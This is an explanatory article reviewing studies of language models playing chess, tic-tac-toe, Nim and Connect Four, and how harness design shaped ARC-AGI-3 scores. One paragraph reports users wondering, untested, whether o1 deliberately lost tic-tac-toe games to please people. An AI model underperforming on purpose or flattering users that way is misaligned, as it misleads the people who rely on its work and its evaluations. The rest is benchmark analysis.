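A model can lose by breaking the rules or by playing badly, and a single rating combines the two. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) counted these losses separately. Each model played Black in 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. On its turn, a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid replies to one prompt or went ten exchanges without moving.

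The 15 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did far better than the 29 others:

| Average share of games | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid replies or failure to move | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The losses in the bottom row are poor evidence about chess skill. Any model could ask for the legal moves, so a model that still failed to make a legal move was mostly failing to follow the instructions. We don't know how well it would otherwise have played.

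Draws are better evidence of weak play. GPT-4o never lost through an invalid reply, but against an opponent that moved at random, it drew 27 of 30 games and won only one. Saplin, who started the project, had found that a random player with White beats another random player in 10.5% of games, so GPT-4o's single win is no better than random play.

The researchers also used a chess engine to judge individual moves, counting a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning mode, blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for o4-mini on medium effort. One reasoning model, o3 on medium effort, won all 30 games.

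Against a chess engine, o3 on low effort earned a rating of about 758. The engine's ratings come from Chess.com, where 758 is slightly above average. The public list rates o3 at 1334, but it uses its own Lichess scale, so the higher number doesn't mean o3 played better there.

Small changes to the harness had large effects on scores. In the standard set-up, o4-mini on low effort scored 73.3% against the random player, counting a draw as half a win. It scored 96.7% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to reply with a move. Without the option of asking for legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose to 86.7%. With 30 games per condition, chance could easily explain o4-mini's 13-point rise, but probably not its 23-point rise when the prompt supplied the board and legal moves.

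### Recall or reasoning?

In August 2025 The Spectator's chess column described games between language models as "woeful", though the openings often made sense. Almost every game began with the Sicilian Defence, which people write about a great deal. The models may have recalled the openings and then struggled once they had to work out moves themselves, or later positions may simply be harder.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate recall from reasoning without access to the training data. They made three sets of 500 positions:

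- familiar positions, which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players
- random-play positions, which came from ten random moves by each side and were absent from the database
- scattered positions, in which the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side stood on random squares

The researchers gave each model a position in standard notation and asked for the best move. On their lowest reasoning settings, all the models did worse as the positions became less familiar. Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of random-play positions and 51.6% of scattered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% is partly due to a length limit, which 40% of its answers to scattered positions hit. Among the rest, 54.3% were illegal.

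Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence because the rules are the same in every position. That seems right, although scattered positions may also offer more ways to break the rules. In one of them, GPT-5 on minimal effort made a capture that left White still in check. A person who knows the rules might also overlook a check on such a strange board, and the researchers had no human players for comparison.

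Their evidence on move quality is weaker. They measured how many hundredths of a pawn each move lost compared with an engine's choice, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 in familiar positions and 299 in scattered ones, about 25 times as much. But the average loss for Leela Chess Zero, the engine they used for comparison, also varied between sets of positions, from 3.9 to 53.7, a ratio of about 14. Some of GPT-5's decline probably reflects harder positions rather than a lack of memorized ones.

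More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in random-play positions and 65% in scattered ones. But the researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the percentage gain per 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) was 22.5% in familiar positions and only 3.8% in scattered ones. This measure is biased against scattered positions, because GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each, so even perfect play would have counted as a gain of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most in scattered positions, where it cut the average loss by nearly 550.

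The study is therefore good evidence that, with little or no reasoning, these models apply the rules less reliably in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones. It is much weaker evidence that reasoning only helps them remember.

### Queen: a chess engine inside a language model

Queen, a model from Princeton University, has a higher chess rating than any general-purpose language model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes how Queen joins a small general language model to Leela Chess Zero's neural network. Leela's network processes the board, and extra layers pass its internal results to the language model, which writes out a move and an explanation.

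The researchers first trained the connecting layers on questions about positions, such as which pieces attack a given square. They then trained the system on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave it a rating of 1782. In seven further rounds, the system analysed the positions that would follow from its own candidate moves, and another language model merged these analyses into a better explanation of the original position. The researchers filtered out bad examples with the engine Stockfish and trained the system on the rest. Its rating rose to 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess.

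Without Leela's network, the rating was 514. The researchers measured this before the seven further rounds, so the fair comparison is with 1782, not 2697. The 514 also looks like a floor rather than a real estimate, because they gave the same rating to another model that had lost all 32 of its games.

The puzzle results show that the system needed Leela's knowledge of chess, and that the language model also had to learn how to use it. Before the further rounds, the full system avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. This fell to 9.7% when a written list of the pieces replaced Leela's network, and to 1.3% when the researchers kept the network but skipped the training on questions.

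To check whether Queen was just copying Leela, Bhaskar and colleagues gave Queen 1,000 positions that each had at least five good moves. Queen's move differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them, but 85.3% of its choices were among Leela's top five. This suggests that Queen doesn't just repeat Leela's first choice, though it doesn't show that Queen could find good moves without Leela.

The rating of 2697 measures how well the whole system plays chess. It provides very little evidence about the language model's ability to reason outside chess, because most of the skill came from an engine's network and from training that used another engine to check moves.

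Queen's rating doesn't even show that it understands chess better than its rivals in every respect. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the models' explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used chess concepts correctly and avoided false statements. Queen got 2.76, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.94 and Sol 3.61. Sol may have favoured its own explanations, but that wouldn't explain why Queen scored below Luna, which is rated 875 points lower. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) argues that testing only the quality of moves is too narrow. Its benchmark also covers the rules, recurring patterns, judging positions and choosing a fitting comment.

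The Princeton ratings are another reason to distrust a single number. They put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its 2178 on the public list. But they put Sol at 2071 and Luna at 1822, compared with 1587 and 735 on the public list at the same reasoning setting. Both scales come from Lichess, although the Princeton one is for fast games. All eight Princeton opponents were rated 1978 or higher, so by the Elo formula Luna's 1822 corresponds to only about three points from 32 games. One point would have given it a rating of about 1600. Chance could therefore shift Luna's rating by hundreds of points, but a player whose true rating was 735 would almost certainly have scored nothing.

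### Reasoning test or separate skill?

Kolasani and colleagues argue that chess is a good reasoning test because it is hard to memorise. Fixed questions can leak into training data, but a full game soon reaches positions that no one has played before. Evaluators can also use stronger opponents as models improve. To check how quickly games reach new positions, Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games of strong play and looked up each position in a database of 2.7 million games. The share of positions found in the database fell rapidly after the opening and was lowest around move 30.

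Kolasani and colleagues also found a moderate positive correlation between models' chess scores and their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Epoch AI (2025), which runs its own chess-puzzle benchmark, calls the broader significance of chess "low" but thinks such puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning.

But a model can play well without writing out any reasoning. The instruct model only continues the text it receives, yet its rating of 1643 is close to the 1587 of GPT-5.6 Sol (high), a reasoning model released almost three years later. KinGPT solves most checkmate puzzles and can do nothing else. Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's puzzle data, so a model doesn't need to have seen the exact positions before, though the patterns in them may be familiar.

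The ratings also vary by developer in a way that general ability doesn't easily explain. The nine highest-rated language-model entries on the public list are all versions of Google's Gemini, although several had played fewer than 15 games. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch's index, ranks below all nine. Google may have used more chess data or rewarded good play during training, but outsiders can't tell from the ratings.

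Chess ratings are therefore a poor way to compare the general ability of unrelated models, because their developers may have given them very different amounts of chess training. Comparing the same model on different reasoning settings is more informative, since its training stays the same. GPT-5's rise from 201 on minimal effort to 1085 on medium is good evidence that reasoning improved its play. GPT-5.5 rose from 103 without reasoning to 523 on low effort, but its rating was no higher on the highest setting, at 501. Its result on ChessBench suggests that the harness may have limited its rating, in which case even this comparison would be weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

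## How do language models play tic-tac-toe and other simple board games?

A language model's chess rating may depend heavily on the chess in its training data. Tic-tac-toe takes far less knowledge to play well, and researchers can mark every move right or wrong, as they can in Nim.

### Early tests

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024) had four OpenAI models play tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Battleship against an opponent that moved at random. The model always went first and had to reply with only the coordinates of its move, so it could not reason in writing. An illegal move at tic-tac-toe lost the game.

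Each model played at several temperature settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At their best temperatures, GPT-3.5 won 53% of its tic-tac-toe games, GPT-4o-mini 61%, GPT-4 77% and GPT-4o 92%. A program that played perfectly won 99.6% and drew the rest. A first player who picks free squares at random beats a random opponent about 58% of the time, so GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than random play and GPT-4o-mini barely better.

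Raising only the temperature, from 0 to 0.5, increased GPT-4o's win rate from 50% to 92% and GPT-4o-mini's from 10% to 59%. At temperature 0, these models always gave the same answer to the same board, so one bad move in a common position could lose the same game repeatedly.

All four models could describe good strategy when asked. GPT-3.5 advised taking the centre and blocking the opponent, but it often lost because it tried to play on a middle-row square that was already taken. In Connect Four, the models kept choosing the middle column even when it was full, though their best win rates were between 76% and 80%. Because of its invalid moves, GPT-4o won no games of Battleship.

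Around the end of 2024, a user of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reported beating it at tic-tac-toe repeatedly in one conversation, always with the same fork (a move that makes two threats at once). Reasoning models should play better than other language models, since they can check every line on the board before answering. When the user urged o1 to try something new, it seemed to change its moves at random, and it conceded the last game when it was one move from winning. The user found this funny, given how fast AI was improving on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Other users got similar results and wondered whether o1 was losing on purpose to please people, or whether a record of lost games led it to keep playing as a losing player would, but nobody tested these ideas properly.

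*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 412 questions that each give a position and ask for the next move. Some are about ordinary tic-tac-toe and the rest are about three new variants, including one played on the corners of two joined cubes. Reasoning models scored an average of 41 percentage points lower on these games than on a set of high-school mathematics problems, but only 5 points lower than on the much harder AIME contest. DeepSeek-R1 got 88.9% on ordinary tic-tac-toe, 58.9% on the cube version and 79.8% on the AIME.

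Mishra and colleagues had expected the models to find the games easier than the mathematics, because people find the games easy. The scores are hard to compare, though, since 80% on one test can take much more ability than 80% on another. The answer key is also too strict, because when a player has no immediate win and nothing to block, it accepts only moves that create a fork, even though another move can sometimes force a win a turn later.

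### Against a perfect opponent

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested newer models against a program that plays perfectly. Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim, going first in half of them. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the best possible result was 100 draws. The Nim games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 matches, and whoever took the last match lost. The second player can always win from that position, so a model could win at most the 50 games in which it went second.

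| Model | Tic-tac-toe: drawn | Lost | Invalid move | Nim: won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 22 | 2 | 44 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 12 | 8 | 47 | 53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 16 | 0 | 49 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 9 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
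| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Even GPT-5 nano made mistakes on only 12% of the moves where a mistake was possible. But a game has about two such moves, and a perfect opponent exploits every mistake, so the model failed to draw about a quarter of its games.

Six of the nine models played Nim perfectly, but only one did so at tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý suggest that this is because Nim has a short formula, the nim-sum, while tic-tac-toe requires checking the board for lines, blocks and forks. Unlike an AlphaZero-style program, a language model may know the formula from its training text. The version of Nim in which taking the last match loses needs only one extra rule. A player follows the ordinary strategy until it would leave only heaps of one, then leaves an odd number of them. From [1,1,3], the winning move in ordinary Nim is to take all three matches from the last heap. In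 this version the player takes two, leaving [1,1,1], and the opponent has to take the last match.

Eight of the nine models wrote more per move in Nim than in tic-tac-toe, and GPT-5.4 wrote about two and a half times as much, so the formula didn't save them any work. It may have made the extra reasoning reliable. Memory could also explain the results, because [1,3,5,7] is a popular starting layout and the game has only 384 positions, a tenth as many as the smallest board in the AlphaZero-style experiments. Testing larger and less common heaps would help distinguish these explanations.

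Games against a perfect opponent also can't show how well a model takes advantage of mistakes. In Nim, the perfect program always won the 50 games in which the model went first. GPT-5 mini won 49 of the 50 games it could win against that program, but lost 12 of 100 against a random player. Most of those losses probably came when it went first and the random player happened to make the right replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100 of its games against the random player.

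The models made invalid moves mainly in tic-tac-toe. Across all models and opponents, they made only one in 2,700 games of Nim. GPT-OSS 120B lost 8 tic-tac-toe games through invalid moves against the perfect program and 23 against a weaker one, which chose its moves by playing out random games from each option. Rada and Lisý think the weaker program's odd moves led to unfamiliar positions. But a random opponent plays even odder moves, and GPT-OSS made invalid moves in only 7 games against it, though those games may also have been shorter.

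Some of the other mistakes came from limits on reasoning. GPT-5 mini chose a best move 75.8% of the time at low reasoning effort and 92.2% at high effort, where it wrote five times as much.

Models can also play better with experience if the software around them supplies it. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5 nano, on medium effort, review its moves after every game and turn the lessons into a short list of rules, which it saw in later games. After 100 practice games it drew 86.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a version that remembered only its moves and the results. A cruder version never drew, mostly because its answers were invalid or unreadable. All three versions used the same model, so a tester who had seen only the crudest one would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

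The models did much worse at Connect Four, which has simple rules but no formula as short as Nim's. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 had each won every game against a random opponent, but each lost all ten games against a program that chooses moves by playing out random games. They made about ten moves per game on average before losing. Ten losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to 28% for any one model, but thirty losses across three leading models are hard to attribute to bad luck.

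### Can models follow the rules?

A model might play badly because it loses track of the position or misapplies the rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested for these errors separately from playing strength. Four models were given the rules of 35 games in a formal language designed for programs that play unfamiliar games. The models had to work out the position after one move and after several, list every legal move, and make up a legal sequence of moves and give the resulting position.

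In this language, a position is a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square. One score, the Jaccard index, is the number of facts that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has ten facts and the model gives nine of them plus a wrong one, it scores 9/11, or 0.82. The stricter score counts only lists that are exactly right, so this answer would score zero.

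Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, got 95.6% of positions exactly right when it was given the current position and one move. When it also had to work out the starting position from the rules, it got 86.3% right after one move and 73.4% after five. A 4% chance of error on each further move would produce almost exactly that decline (0.863 × 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.73). GPT-OSS 120B got 34.7% right after one move and 38.9% after five, so its errors can't have come mainly from losing track over a long sequence.

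Gemini 2.5 Pro found chess harder than the small games, apart from one strange result in a miniature version of checkers:

| Exactly right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chess | Connect Four | Large tic-tac-toe | Tiny checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one given move | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All legal moves | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position after five moves from the start | 65% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

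The 15% for chess is low partly because the scoring is strict. Leaving out one of the 30 or so legal moves in a typical position makes the whole list wrong. The model averaged 0.78 on the Jaccard index, which gives credit for partly correct lists.

The score of zero on tiny checkers comes from a quirk in the written rules. The starting position lists both black and white squares, but the rules carry only the black ones forward, so the correct list drops the white squares after the first move. The models kept them, as most people probably would. They failed to apply the rules as written, but this doesn't mean they can't follow a game of checkers.

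The set also includes reversed versions of Connect Four and large tic-tac-toe, in which a player who completes a line loses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got perfect scores on these when working out the position after five moves. This is little evidence of whether it could adapt its strategy, because reversing the goal changes who wins but hardly affects where the pieces go. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 20% on reversed tic-tac-toe after one move, compared with 100% on the ordinary game. After five moves, the scores were much closer, at 80% and 90%. Confusion about the rules should have got worse over a longer sequence, so the model probably had some difficulty writing out the early positions instead.

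Świechowski and colleagues tested how much the models relied on familiar words by replacing names such as "cell" with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings of characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after five moves fell from 73.4% to 58.3% with placeholders, 52.3% with unrelated words and 64.3% with random strings. Unrelated words may have lowered the score most because their usual meanings interfered. The researchers call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS, whose score fell from 38.9% to between 1.4% and 8.3%. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 65% to 55% with placeholders, a difference of two answers out of 20, which is no clear sign that the model depended on recognising chess.

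### Tournaments between models and with people

*Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) ran tournaments between 20 models in five board games. The rankings changed from game to game, whereas the same models should have come out on top in all five if one general skill decided who wins. Qwen2.5-Max came last at tic-tac-toe but third at Gomoku, a game of five in a row on a larger board. Some of this variation is chance, because each pair of models met only three times in each game. The paper also reports long loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and so on back to A, and takes them as a sign that models have different strengths. But 20 players who decided their matches by coin toss would almost always produce such loops too.

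The number of draws is more informative. The average model drew only one or two of its 19 tic-tac-toe games, although good players should draw nearly all of them and even random players draw about 13%. Most chess games ended in draws, often because the players repeated positions. So the chess ratings were close together mainly because few models could turn an advantage into a win.

None of these tests had human players. A small pilot in 2025 did, with the organiser's friends and family, mostly beginners, taking turns to play for the human side. They faced four OpenAI models and a random player in three familiar games and three that the organiser had invented to be about as complex. Each pair of players met once in each game, which made 90 matches in all. With one point for a win and half for a draw, the top two scored as follows, out of a possible five:

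| Game | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5 | 4 |
| Fantastical Chess (new) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Go, on a small board | 5 | 4 |
| Shove (new) | 4 | 5 |
| Connect Four | 4 | 5 |
| Hugs and Kisses (new) | 1 | 5 |

The beginners beat GPT-5 at both kinds of chess and at Go, and GPT-5 won the other three matches. GPT-5 scored 13 points out of 15 in the familiar games and 14 in the new ones, so knowing the familiar games gave it no visible advantage. The organiser had expected an advantage, and concluded that GPT-5 hadn't memorised enough chess for it to matter.

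A single match per pairing can show very little, because even a player with only a 5% chance of winning might win that match. If GPT-5 and the beginners had been evenly matched at every game, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance of the beginners winning both kinds of chess and GPT-5 winning both of the simplest games, Connect Four and Hugs and Kisses. The pattern is suggestive, but a few dozen matches between GPT-5 and people in each game would be much better evidence.

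### Which contrast holds?

Some results show language models playing chess well and simple games badly, but other models have different combinations of strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the highest-rated language models at chess. It drew every game of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent and won every winnable game of Nim, but lost all ten games of Connect Four. In the pilot, GPT-5 won at Connect Four but lost to beginners at chess. Some early models lost to a random player at tic-tac-toe, but most chat models of that time also played chess poorly.

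People's sense of which games are simple is also a poor guide to which games models play well. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, so it is the same game. Most people would find this version harder, because they can see a line on a grid at a glance but have to add up the numbers. Seven of the nine models played it slightly better than ordinary tic-tac-toe, and none played it worse. Qwen 3.5's share of best moves rose from 94.9% to 100%. The square is a well-known puzzle, so text about it may have helped the models.

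When the same game became a story about crossing a river in three jumps, Qwen 3.5's share of best moves dropped to 72.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still made no mistakes. The best strategy was the same in all three versions, so for some models the difficulty must depend heavily on the game's description.

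## When a model fails simple games, is the model or the test at fault?

Some models played tic-tac-toe better or worse depending only on how Rada and Lisý described the game. The harness can make an even bigger difference. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games with no stated rules or goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. Leading models scored below 1% at first. By November one had scored 100%, but part of that rise came from a change in how the foundation ran the test.

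### Games without instructions

Each game has at least six levels. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and replies with one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game doesn't change until the model acts. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

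In one of the games, ls20, the player carries a symbol across a map and has to change it to match a target before running out of energy. Nobody tells the player any of this. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects so players would have to experiment. They also checked that, apart from some easy opening levels, random play would almost never win a level.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

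### The human baseline

The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco to find out how well people play. About ten people tried each game once. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but a typical person can't solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. In the game bp35, 2 of 14 people finished.

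The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Many players dropped out before the late levels, so the better players set the baselines there. The first version used the second-best player's number of actions, which was even stricter. The foundation relaxed it in April 2026 because one lucky choice early in a level could decide who came second.

### How the score works

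The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for one level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The most it can get for a level is 115%, and an unfinished level counts as zero. Later levels carry more weight: level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Here is an invented game with six levels:

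| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the model scores 4.03/21, or 19%, on a game where it completed two-thirds of the levels. Without the squaring, it would have scored 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one.

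A very low score means the model made very little progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring of 2026. If every game had six levels, a model could get that score by winning only the first level of five games at human speed and no levels in the other fifty.

People would not score 100% on this scale either. The Decoder warned at the launch that the human and machine scores measured different things, since the human 100% only meant that somebody had finished each game. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

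### From under 1% to 100%

These are the main results on the semi-private games:

| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Provider Adapter | 100% |

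The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same bare interface and carries the model's visible replies forward as notes. The Provider Adapter also uses the developer's own features for managing memory. The foundation's results list gives GPT-6.2's score of 100% without naming the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model achieved it with the Provider Adapter.

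The change of harness makes the rise look steeper than it was. When GPT-6 came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same, and says the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. That is still a very large gain in two months, and none of it came from the adapter.

### What the Standard harness threw away

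At first, ARC Prize blamed the low scores on the models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 recorded games and found three common problems. The models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the general rule. They mistook the games for famous ones such as Tetris or Breakout. They could also win a level without learning from it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It still believed this on the second level, where it needed to push shapes into place, and got stuck.

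OpenAI found another cause when it investigated the results of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model writes out private reasoning before each reply, but the harness deleted that reasoning after every action. Although the model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, it had to work out the game again each turn.

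The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids would fit. People need about 50 actions for one level of the game vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

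OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra support it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% under the Standard harness, depending on its reasoning effort. Under the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. The best adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

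In the Standard results, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% on low effort, an odd drop that fits OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning off, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. On low effort, some of that thinking may happen in private and then be discarded. This is a guess, but it's hard to see why else a little reasoning would halve the score.

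It is less clear how much of the spring's failures the harness explains, because OpenAI tested a later model. A model that forgets its reasoning after every move would probably struggle to carry lessons from one level to the next, but lost memory doesn't explain as well why a model would mistake ls20 for Breakout.

The tripling also led to a misleading comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* ranked Sol's new 38.3% above Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's score.

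There is also no reliable way to convert scores between the two sets. The technical report describes the public games as easier, while the foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set.

### Which settings are fair?

In response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He allowed general settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and anyone who uses the developer's interface can turn them on. Retained reasoning and compaction both qualify. Chollet accepted that models would then run under different conditions, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

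The case for a common harness is that if every developer brings its own software, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model rather than a better model. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, where it had scored zero without help. On bp35, it scored zero with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, and argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need task-specific help.

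A common harness also lets outsiders see more of what a model carries forward. Under the Standard harness, all of it is in the model's visible notes, whereas the adapter passes along reasoning that the foundation can't read.

But remembering your own reasoning isn't task-specific help, because people use it in every game. The foundation says that people and models received identical information. That is true of the games themselves, but the human testers could also remember why they had made their last move. The adapter gives a model conditions closer to theirs in this respect.

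The same software can also handicap some models more than others. Deleting private reasoning hurts a model trained to think in private much more than one that does most of its thinking in its replies. The Decoder mentions another dispute, over whether the foundation used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude. If it did, the difference in interfaces explains part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%.

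Since September the foundation has offered both kinds of result, and it promises in its testing policy to label them. The Standard score shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter score shows what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game at all.

### Systems built around a model

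Other teams have done much more than switch on two settings. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model test its ideas about a game. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports wrong predictions, and the model corrects the program. The model can then search for a winning plan inside the program without using any actions in the real game. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first result the program didn't predict.

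With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. On the ten longest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system. Its score fell to 58.8% when it kept its ideas in prose instead of a program, and to 52.4% when the harness didn't stop at unexpected results.

Together with OpenAI's figures, these tests give four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games:

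| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 62.3% |
| In Schema | 96.7% |

Codex is a general product that lets a model keep notes in files and run code. Nobody designed it for these games, yet it took Sol more than halfway from the lowest score to the highest.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and only need the right harness. They are right that Sol's 13.3% badly understated what it could do. But Schema also supplies a method that people designed, so the 96.7% doesn't show that Sol would have thought of testing its ideas so carefully by itself.

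NVIDIA (2026) used a different method to get a similar result. It gave new tools for playing the games to AVO, an agent it had built and used to speed up code for graphics chips. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%. NVIDIA compares this with a 30% baseline for Opus 5, but that figure matches the model's semi-private score, so the two results probably come from different games.

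Near-perfect scores on the public games are weak evidence, because anyone can study those games in advance. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Schema and AVO did much more, since they had to work out the games as they played. Schema also helped on DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules. On its 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra on medium effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it. The difference was smaller at maximum effort, where it won 21 with Schema and 19 without.

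Specialised systems can do well on hidden games too. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. That is more than Astra scored under the Standard harness, though on a different hidden set. Tufa Labs built its system for the contest, so the score isn't evidence that the system would be good at anything else.

A model can also build part of its own harness. When the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to plan routes, another to predict the patrols and a third to check those predictions against what had happened. This is close to the method that Schema imposes, but Astra came up with it unprompted. The foundation doesn't use these runs for comparisons with people, because its human testers had no such tools.

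### Why ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide

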